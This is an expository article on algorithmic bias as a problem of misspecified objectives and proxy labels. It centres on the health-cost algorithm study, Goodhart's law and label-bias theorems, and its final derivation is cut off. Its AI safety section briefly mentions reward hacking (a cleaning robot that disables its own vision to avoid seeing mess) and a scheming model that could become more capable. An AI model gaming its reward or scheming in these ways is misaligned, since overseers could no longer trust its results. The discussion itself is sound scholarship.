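# Algorithmic bias as a problem of misspecified objectives

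## The claim that biased algorithms are misaligned

Algorithmic bias is systematic and unfair disadvantage to some groups of people caused by a computer system's outputs. For example, a screening program might rank applicants of one race below equally able applicants of another. AI alignment is the task of making an AI system's behaviour match the intentions or values of the relevant people, though researchers disagree about who those people are. Research on bias has mostly been separate from research on AI safety, the field in which the term "alignment" became common. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that safety researchers often treat bias as marginal to their field, and argue that it is part of AI safety.

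Some researchers argue that many biased algorithms did exactly what their builders trained them to do, but that the target was wrong. The best-known case is an American health-care algorithm that predicted what patients would cost, when it was meant to determine how much care they needed. If these researchers are right, better learning will not fix this kind of bias, because the system already predicts its target well.

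### How a predictive model is built

Most of the algorithms in dispute are predictive models. An employer who wants one for screening applicants starts from records of past hires. Each record holds features, which are inputs such as schooling and years of experience, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, say the rating a manager gave after a year. Training adjusts a formula f until its outputs come close to the labels, and the objective function defines "close". A common choice is the average squared error over n records:

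(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Here xᵢ stands for the features of person i and yᵢ for that person's label, and the objective uses no other information about that person. With unlimited data and a flexible enough formula, the f that minimises the objective is E(Y | x), the average label among people with features x.

The model gives each new applicant a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score leads to action. The course text *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* notes that this choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a score s can be trusted as the probability that a patient is ill, and that missing an ill patient is nine times as harmful as calling in a healthy one. Calling the patient in then does less expected harm than not doing so whenever 9s exceeds 1 − s, so the threshold should be 0.1.

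The choice of label is harder. The employer wants good employees, but the records have no column for how good an employee is. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a data science project as a series of difficult translations from a practical problem into a question that data can answer. Here, job performance is the true outcome and the manager's rating is a proxy target for it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the gap between the two "target-construct mismatch". Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, concludes that accuracy is always relative to an output variable that somebody chose. A model can therefore predict ratings very accurately and still predict poorly who will do the job well.

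People easily confuse a proxy target with a proxy feature, an input that carries information about a protected trait. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of Ted, who builds a résumé screener and leaves out race because he wants no racial bias. The system picks up race anyway from names, addresses and colleges, and its decisions come out biased. The inputs are only half of that story, as a little algebra shows. Let Y* be true merit, let A equal 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and suppose managers rate members of that group too low by an amount b, so that Y = Y* − bA. A perfectly trained model then outputs

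f(x) = E(Y* | x) − b · P(A = 1 | x)

The error in the label, b, is label bias, and it comes from the proxy target. The proxy features determine how much it lowers each person's score, with a larger deduction the more strongly their name and address suggest membership of the group. If the features carried no information about the group, everyone would lose the same amount and the ranking would not change. The postcode would also do no harm by this route if b were zero, however much it revealed.

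### Where an objective can go wrong

The vocabulary for faults of this sort comes largely from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where things went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

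Sometimes the designer specifies the wrong objective, so that maximising it would do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision, and a robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. In other cases the designer could recognise the right result but cannot check for it often. For example, the cleaning robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but staff could confirm only occasionally that it had done so. In the remaining cases the objective is right, but the robot learns the wrong behaviour because its training data are too few or badly chosen, or its model is too simple. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office.

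The test for a wrong objective also applies to prediction. An objective is misspecified if perfect learning would not close the gap between it and the intended objective. Label bias seems to be a clear instance, because more data improves the model's estimates of both terms in the formula above without removing the deduction for group membership. The distinction between a wrong objective and one that is expensive to evaluate is less clear in practice. Employers train on managers' ratings partly because carefully assessing every past hire would cost too much, so the wrong objective results from a shortage of good measurements.

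Amodei and colleagues did not apply their taxonomy to discrimination, so anyone who uses it to diagnose discrimination is extending it. They mention fairness in their introduction as one of several worries about AI, and say that they will discuss another class of problem. Near the end they list fairness again, beside privacy, security and abuse, among topics that are closely related to accidents or overlap with them.

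### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) attribute the alignment problem to the difference between the reward function a designer specifies and what the relevant humans value, including the designer, the user and others whom the system affects. Under this view, accidents are one kind of misalignment among several. They write that fairness and bias are "fundamentally alignment problems" because the technical work on fairness tries to fit algorithmic decisions to complicated human goals, such as telling applicants apart by ability but not by gender or race.

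The argument draws on the economics of contracts. An employer could align a worker's interests perfectly with a contract that fixed the reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody can write such a contract. The parties cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter, and it is sometimes wiser to leave a term open and renegotiate later. Even an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each of these reasons, since designers overlook side effects, limit engineering costs, want behaviour that no known technique can teach a system, and put off decisions until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine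 and largely unavoidable.

One result they borrow is that strong rewards for the easily measured part of a job draw effort away from the part that is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. This bears closely on bias because fair treatment is usually in the part that is hard to measure. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target, is closely related.

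Human contracts work tolerably well despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a worker whose contract mentions only moving boxes, but who still walks around a vase in the way. A robot given the same instructions has no access to those implied terms. In hiring, the parallel to the worker would be a recruiter who is told only to find good salespeople but knows that the law forbids discrimination. The parallel is limited, since human recruiters discriminate too, often because custom taught them to.

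The argument's implications for bias in particular are less certain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield assert the link in a few lines and give few cases. One is the Google system that tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas. They suggest that such a system might also be rewarded according to wider returns to the company, such as network size or negative publicity, which these tags would probably have made worse. Yet a system that had learned perfectly to label photographs would never have made the mistake, so by the 2016 perfect-learning test the learning failed and the objective was not wrong. The objective may still have failed to penalise errors according to their seriousness, if it treated a grave insult as no worse than mixing up two breeds of dog. That defect matters only while the system still makes errors. The contract argument thus covers more cases than the perfect-learning test,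 and the strength of the claim that bias is misalignment depends on which of them its defender uses.

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) use the term "social value misalignment" for technology that fits neither values such as fairness nor what society wants from it. Their examples are algorithms that stereotype, face-analysis systems that perform poorly for women and non-white people, and the health-care case. They criticize most technical research for focusing on one person instructing one machine. Instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed or unethical, so in their view a system that affects many people should embody principles that those people widely endorse.

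This usage has spread. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 language-technology papers from 2022 to 2025 and found a cluster of 45 that frame alignment as measuring and reducing bias, often without stating the values at stake. But if any unfair outcome counts as misalignment, then all unfair algorithms are misaligned by definition, and calling one misaligned does not explain whether the label, the data or the institution was at fault.

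### Two objections

Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, uses "alignment" in a much narrower sense. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want. In his example, an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. Christiano also warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but few people make that their aim. A formula that estimates medical costs hardly tries to do anything. If it did try, but misunderstood what the hospital wanted, it would still be intent aligned, like the assistant who bought apples.

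Defenders of the claim can answer with a looser definition of agency. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, which includes systems that classify images. This answer works but adds little, because the "goal" of a cost predictor is only its objective function. It seems better to give up the word "trying" and keep the substantive claim that the builders optimised one thing and wanted another.

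The concession limits what researchers in the two fields can learn from each other. Lessons about badly chosen objectives apply to both, but lessons about systems that conceal their aims don't apply to a cost predictor. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment: performing tasks reliably, having good effects on society, and avoiding an AI takeover. Work that serves one can set back another. For example, reducing a language model's factual errors reduces misinformation but may also make a scheming model more capable.

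*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tests the accident taxonomy against real failures and raises a different objection. Raji and Dobbe argue that calling failures accidents assumes a benevolent designer whose intentions the system fails to carry out, when those who control a system can knowingly set its priorities against the interests of people with less power. Their example is Netflix, which ran a contest to improve its recommendations and faced a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private viewing records. They also discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Managers could check on the vehicles' operators but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. Rewriting an objective function would not have fixed that. Nor would it help if a lender knows that its model makes a profit by turning away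 a poor district and keeps using it, because the objective already matches the lender's intention.

Korinek and Balwit reply here too, by distinguishing direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, with the goals of everyone it affects. Ted's screener is directly misaligned, since Ted did not want the results he got. The lender's model is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield allow for a similar reply when they include affected people among the relevant humans, and LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats conflicts over whose interests count as a separate axis, alongside objectives and information. On this reply, the lender's model still counts as misaligned, but not because anyone misspecified its objective, and the remedy is a law or a regulator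 with the power to make the lender want something else.

This dispute is also political. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) includes the charge that a narrow focus on reward functions, together with talk of dangerous misaligned AI, helps developers evade accountability. The charge has some force against loose talk of algorithms going astray. It is weaker against the claim about targets if we separate where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, as *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) recommends. For example, a bias in the label can be traced to whoever chose that label.

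### Biases that the claim does not obviously cover

A face-recognition system trained on few dark-skinned faces makes more mistakes on them. Jha and colleagues attribute such cases to unrepresentative training data and class them as harms from incompetence rather than misdirected competence. Under the perfect-learning test, the objective is not at fault, because enough photographs of the underrepresented group would remove the disparity.

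The objective still matters somewhat, because an average error weights each group by its size. If a group makes up 2% of the records, a change to the model that raises its error rate by ten percentage points adds 0.2 points to the average. If the same change lowers everyone else's error rate by 0.3 points, it subtracts about 0.29, so training favours the change. A designer who cared equally about each group would have rejected it. As with the photo tags, the choice of objective causes harm here only because the model is imperfect.

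Other biases arise outside the model. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, place algorithmic bias within value alignment but argue that a fair component does not guarantee a fair system. They cite a child-welfare office that introduced a more accurate risk model, which caseworkers then overrode more often than the evidence justified. They also cite simulations of predictive policing in which a program sends officers to districts with a high rate of discovered crime, the officers discover more crime there, and the program uses the new records to send still more officers.

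Scholars disagree about how to classify predictive policing. LaCroix treats biased arrest records as a faulty proxy for the real objective, while Jha and colleagues class predictive policing, like face recognition, among the harms from incompetence. The 2016 test supports LaCroix's view, at least for models that learn from arrests. Even with unlimited arrest records and flawless learning, such a model would still forecast arrests, which depend on how many officers patrol a district as well as on how much crime occurs there.

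## Predicting health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are limited because this care is expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, what it was trained to predict and what later happened to the people it scored, which outsiders rarely get to see for a commercial algorithm. The paper does not name the product, but press reports, including Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary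 of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

### From insurance claims to extra care

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs from the previous year's insurance claims. Its makers left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, so the score ranked patients by their expected cost.

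The health system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of this score for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary-care doctor some background from their records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. For a score R and an outcome Y, this requires

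E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, White)

Whether Black and White patients with similar scores have similar average outcomes depends on which outcome is measured. When the outcome was cost, the averages were similar. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who had only these figures would have found little wrong.

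The condition failed when Y was illness, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts could mislead if doctors recorded illness differently in the two groups, but laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research associates with a 30% difference in mortality.

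The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as difficulties with transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of medicine. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

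Comparing average spending would not have revealed this. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker.

### How equal scores can hide unequal illness

A small linear model shows how the gap arises. Let H be a patient's number of chronic conditions, and let B equal 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients. Suppose each condition adds k dollars to annual cost, and that Black patients cost d dollars less at equal health:

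C = a + kH − dB

If the score is perfectly calibrated for cost, patients with score R cost R dollars on average in both groups. Therefore

R = a + k · E(H | R, White)

R = a + k · E(H | R, Black) − d

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

E(H | R, Black) − E(H | R, White) = d/k

Equal scores therefore hide a gap of d/k conditions, even though the model has no prediction error. The gap grows with the shortfall in spending and shrinks if each illness costs more to treat.

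If d = $1,801 and we assume for illustration that k = $2,000, the hidden gap is 0.9 conditions. This value of k is plausible. *Predictive Models* (Wickstrom, 2011), a presentation for Optum's analytics business, lists weights from an earlier version of Impact Pro that add $1,851 a year for a basic diagnosis of diabetes and $3,362 for heart failure. If k were $3,362, the gap would be only about half a condition.

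The first answer is close to the gap of 1.0 that the study found at the 97th percentile, but partly by luck. Patients in the top 5% of scores cost around $35,000 a year, far more than four or five conditions at $2,000 each, so a straight line fits the sickest patients badly. The model explains the direction of the gap and why better prediction would not remove it, but not how large the gap should be.

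Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. The inputs included each patient's past costs, and someone who received less care than they needed last year will probably receive too little again next year. Past spending could therefore act as a proxy feature and reproduce the label's shortfall in the score, much as names and addresses did in the hiring example.

### Changing only the label

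To find out how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, again without using race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each algorithm on two-thirds of the data and examined the patients with the top 3% of scores in the remaining third. The table shows who was in that group and what share of each outcome they accounted for.

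| Label | Black patients in top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

All three algorithms predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, differing by a few percentage points, yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Obermeyer and colleagues call this label-choice bias. They test for it by training algorithms on different labels and comparing the racial make-up of equally large high-risk groups selected by each one. This comparison does not require observing true health need, so it cannot show on its own which label is closest to that need.

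The researchers estimate that, without the bias, the proportion of Black patients among those automatically selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by swapping a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeating the process until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps rely on each patient's actual illnesses in the year concerned, which an algorithm can only forecast. A hospital that retrained its algorithm should therefore expect something closer to the 26.7% in the table.

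Doctors had a say in enrolment, but their decisions did little to correct the score. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the health system had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's actual enrolment rate, the figure would have been 18.3%. The researchers describe the difference as a small correction, but it was not statistically significant in their test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

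The best evidence that the label caused the bias came from the manufacturer. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new index still included cost, which may account for some of the remaining excess.

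### Whether cost was the wrong target

The case meets the perfect-learning criterion for a misspecified objective more clearly than most. The $1,801 shortfall is in patients' actual bills, so a perfect forecast of those bills would reproduce it. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". More claims data would make the algorithm's cost predictions more accurate but would not remove the bias.

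The criterion assumes, however, that the buyers wanted to find the sickest patients. In response to the study, UnitedHealth Group said its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", Government Technology reported. Brian Powers, who co-wrote the study, largely agreed, telling Medicare Agent News (2019) that the algorithm predicted costs very well and that the problem lay with organisations that used cost as a proxy for need. Those organisations had reasons to care about cost, since many hospitals had signed contracts with insurers that made them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose. If it was the only purpose, one could argue that the objective was not misspecified.

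Predicting total cost is a poor choice even for a buyer who only wants to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes do not reduce spending overall. They prevent medical crises that end in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A buyer who wants to save money should look for patients with high avoidable costs, because a patient whose bills come mostly from an expensive drug that she will need anyway offers little to save. In the label experiments, switching from total to avoidable cost raised the proportion of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%, so even a hospital that cared only about saving money had a reason to change the label, though a weaker one than a hospital that cared about health.

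Wickstrom's presentation lists two business uses for Optum's Impact Pro: choosing patients for medical management and setting insurance premiums. For someone setting premiums, next year's cost is the correct label because it is the outcome they need to predict. When a hospital uses the same prediction to allocate nurses, cost becomes a proxy for health needs. Whether a cost predictor is misspecified therefore depends on its use. The presentation also offers a model that predicts the likelihood of a hospital stay, so buyers had an alternative to predicting cost.

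Health need is also an imperfect target, because the programme would ideally enrol the patients who would benefit most, and health systems only assume that these are the patients with the greatest need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) separates need from benefit. Let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without an intervention and Y(1) the outcome with it. A hospital can rank patients by how badly they are likely to do without help, which depends on E(Y(0) | X), or by how much difference the help would make, E(Y(1) − Y(0) | X). The two rankings can differ, because some very sick patients may gain little from more appointments that would keep a moderately sick patient out of a crisis. The number of chronic conditions is therefore also a proxy, probably a much better one than cost, but the label experiments did not measure who would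 have gained most from the programme.

Many developers chose cost as the label even though health was available, but Liu and colleagues reject the idea that they were naive. Health-care organisations collect much of their data to bill insurers, so they record cost for nearly everyone, while health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Mullainathan (2021), who also co-wrote the study, similarly treats the label as the immediate cause of the bias and the choice of cost over health as the deeper cause. The choice was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

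### What happened afterwards

On 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial-services departments told UnitedHealth Group in a letter to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. It is unclear how that inquiry ended or whether the new label ever reached customers. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, a product page from 2024 or later, advertises the software as a way to find the people who will benefit most from health programmes, but does not name the outcome that the ranking predicts.

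The problem extended beyond one company. *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the health news site STAT, found at least half a dozen other common products that predict cost in a similar way. None of the developers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities. In one case Ross examined, an algorithm scored a white patient four times as high as a Black patient with very similar health problems.

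### Detecting a wrong target

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. One reason is that developers usually test a model on records held back from training, which contain the same label. If the label understates illness in one group, the test data understate it by the same amount, so the model looks accurate.

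Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure something they cannot observe directly, such as depression. They ask whether a questionnaire has construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its designers intended. This includes convergent validity, which means that the questionnaire agrees with other measures of depression, and discriminant validity, which means that it does not mainly pick up something else, such as anxiety. Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to algorithms in 2021. They traced many fairness-related harms to mismatches between an unobservable construct and the proxy a system uses for it, and noted that a model can satisfy a fairness criterion while predicting the wrong thing. The health-care score, for example, was calibrated across races, but as a predictor of cost instead of health need.

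*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test of discriminant validity for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst lists one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the true outcome, and an impermissible one that the model should not predict, such as race. The test checks whether the model predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

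To make the comparison, the analyst first rescales the model's score separately for each outcome, so that it gives the best probabilities it can for that outcome. The analyst then calculates each person's loss, a measure of how far the probability was from what happened. If there is one permissible proxy, the test looks at the difference

Δᵢ = loss on the impermissible outcome − loss on the permissible outcome

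for each person i, and asks whether these differences tend to be above zero. If there are several, it ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted, and compares the impermissible outcome's average rank with the ranks that random shuffling would produce. With four outcomes and no real difference between them, the average would be 2.5. A model passes only if the evidence is strong enough. Any other result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

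Coston's main example uses records of American law students. A simple model used test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, which Coston trained to remove information about race, also failed for race.

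The result for race is less decisive than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Suppose a score contained no information about race at all. After rescaling, it would give every student a 93% probability of being white, and its average loss (using the common logarithmic measure) would be

−(0.93 ln 0.93 + 0.07 ln 0.07) ≈ 0.25

An uninformative score has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, for an outcome that splits students in half, such as above-median grades. A model would have to predict grades extremely well to bring that loss below 0.25, so it could fail the test simply because one race is much more common in the data. Coston's figures for the area under the curve are better evidence against the first model, because this measure does not depend on how common an outcome is. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and it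 was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. The case against the second model is weaker, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than with any of the permissible outcomes.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, on data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score did not pass for age and narrowly missed passing for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston warns that passing would not have made re-arrest a good measure of crime.

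Coston did not apply the test to the health-care algorithm, and the result would depend on what the analyst listed as permissible and impermissible. A hospital that trusted cost as a measure of need would list cost as permissible and race as impermissible, and an accurate cost predictor could well pass. The test would expose the fault only if the hospital listed high cost as the impermissible outcome and flare-ups of illness as the permissible one, which it would do only if it already suspected that the two differed. Obermeyer and colleagues found the difference by linking the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results in patients' medical records.

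## When better prediction of a proxy makes decisions worse

A more accurate cost predictor would have left the racial gap in the health-care algorithm about the same. In other cases, predicting a proxy more accurately, or selecting on it more strictly, makes decisions worse as judged by the true outcome. People often discuss this as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control.

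### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four forms.

The regressional form arises because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play well on average, but less well than their height suggests. In the extremal form, selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal form, the decision-maker's intervention breaks that relationship, as when a teacher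 raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. In the adversarial form, other people break it for their own ends. The usual illustration is a story, perhaps a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The harm from optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it. They study how G changes among the candidates with the highest M as selection becomes stricter. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates falls towards zero, but very slowly, and stricter selection keeps raising G.

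The outcome is worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. When G has an upper limit and ξ follows a power law, stricter selection first raises the average G of those chosen and then lowers it, until the choice is no better than picking at random. Nobody can reach an extreme score on merit alone, so extreme scores come from extreme errors, which good and bad candidates are equally likely to have. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that choosing fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

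These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. That assumption fits label bias poorly, because label bias depends on a person's group, and need often differs between groups too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the distributions are normal and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection still raises the goal. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, stricter selection drives the goal down to its minimum, and faster when the tail is lighter. The weight of the tail therefore only partly explains why selection can lower the goal.

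A decline is also far from inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxy rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. As they optimised the proxy further, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

### Whether the health-cost case is a Goodhart effect

Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients before anyone trained a model on their healthcare costs. The relationship between cost and health already differed between the two groups, so optimisation did not make it collapse. The case therefore does not seem to be a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition.

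The regressional form of Goodhart's law seems to cover the use of cost as a proxy for medical need. Choosing patients for high costs also selects for whatever makes costs exceed need, which in this case included being White. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that any natural definition of the law that includes the regressional form is very broad, and that this form does not feel like what the original law was about. The narrower definition seems more helpful here, because a proxy that was wrong from the start needs a different remedy from one that optimisation has made unreliable.

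Optimisation can make an existing error in a label do more harm, because the same error creates a larger relative gap between groups when selection is stricter. Suppose need follows the same normal distribution in two groups, but a biased label lowers everyone's score in the second group by a quarter of a standard deviation. A threshold that admits half of the first group admits 40% of the second, so members of the second group are 80% as likely to be admitted. A threshold that admits 3% of the first group admits only 1.7% of the second, so they are 55% as likely. When the threshold admits 0.1% of the first group, they are about 42% as likely.

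### Why extra information can hurt

Developers often try to improve a model by giving it more features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when the label is biased, adding features can improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the true outcome. The theorem identifies when this happens, which makes it a clear link between optimisation and bias.

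Let Y be the true outcome and L the label. One model predicts the label from features X, and the other also uses an extra feature Z. With perfect training, their predictions are

V = E(L | X) and U = E(L | X, Z)

Adding Z changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

E[(U − Y)²] − E[(V − Y)²] = E(U²) − E(V²) − 2E[(U − V)Y]

V is the average of U among people with the same X. The difference E(U²) − E(V²) is therefore E[Var(U | X)], and E[(U − V)Y] is E[Cov(U, Y | X)]. So

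change in error = E[Var(U | X)] − 2E[Cov(U, Y | X)]

The variance measures how far the extra feature spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look alike, and it is never negative. The covariance measures whether the predictions move in the same direction as the true outcome. If the label is the true outcome, or differs from it only by random noise unrelated to the features, the two are equal and the error falls, so the usual advice to include every available feature is sound. The extra feature increases the error when the covariance is less than half the variance.

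In a linear case, suppose that among people with the same X, one more unit of Z raises the expected label by c and the expected true outcome by t. Adding Z then changes the error by c(c − 2t) times the average variance of Z given X. If c is positive, adding Z does harm whenever c is more than twice t. A feature can therefore be correlated with the label and the true outcome in the same direction and still make predictions worse, because training on the label gives it too much weight. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues emphasise a simpler condition that is sufficient in the linear case, which is that a feature should be left out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is correlated with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions.

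### Arrest as a proxy for crime

A person's neighbourhood can meet this condition when a model predicts arrests instead of crimes. Suppose Anna and Ben were each arrested twice last year. Police detect half of all offences where Anna lives but only a tenth where Ben lives (these rates are invented), so Anna committed 4 offences and Ben committed 20. Suppose also that comparable people in both places average 8 offences a year, and that next year Anna and Ben will each commit a number halfway between that average and their own total from last year. Anna will then commit 6 offences and Ben 14. At the same detection rates, Anna will be arrested 3 times on average and Ben 1.4 times.

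A model given only their arrest records predicts 2.2 arrests for both. A model also given their neighbourhoods predicts 3 for Anna and 1.4 for Ben. These predictions are exactly right for arrests, but they rank Anna as the greater risk even though Ben will commit more than twice as many crimes. In the theorem's terms, the variance of the second model's predictions is 0.64 and their covariance with offences is −3.2, so the squared error on offences rises by 0.64 + 6.4 = 7.04. The example assumes that neighbourhood has no effect on how often people offend. If people in Anna's area offended much more, knowing where she lived could improve the prediction of offences.

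Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored how much depends on this assumption, using 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but the researchers had no record of who had actually reoffended, so they simulated it. They set the log-odds of reoffending at

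−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

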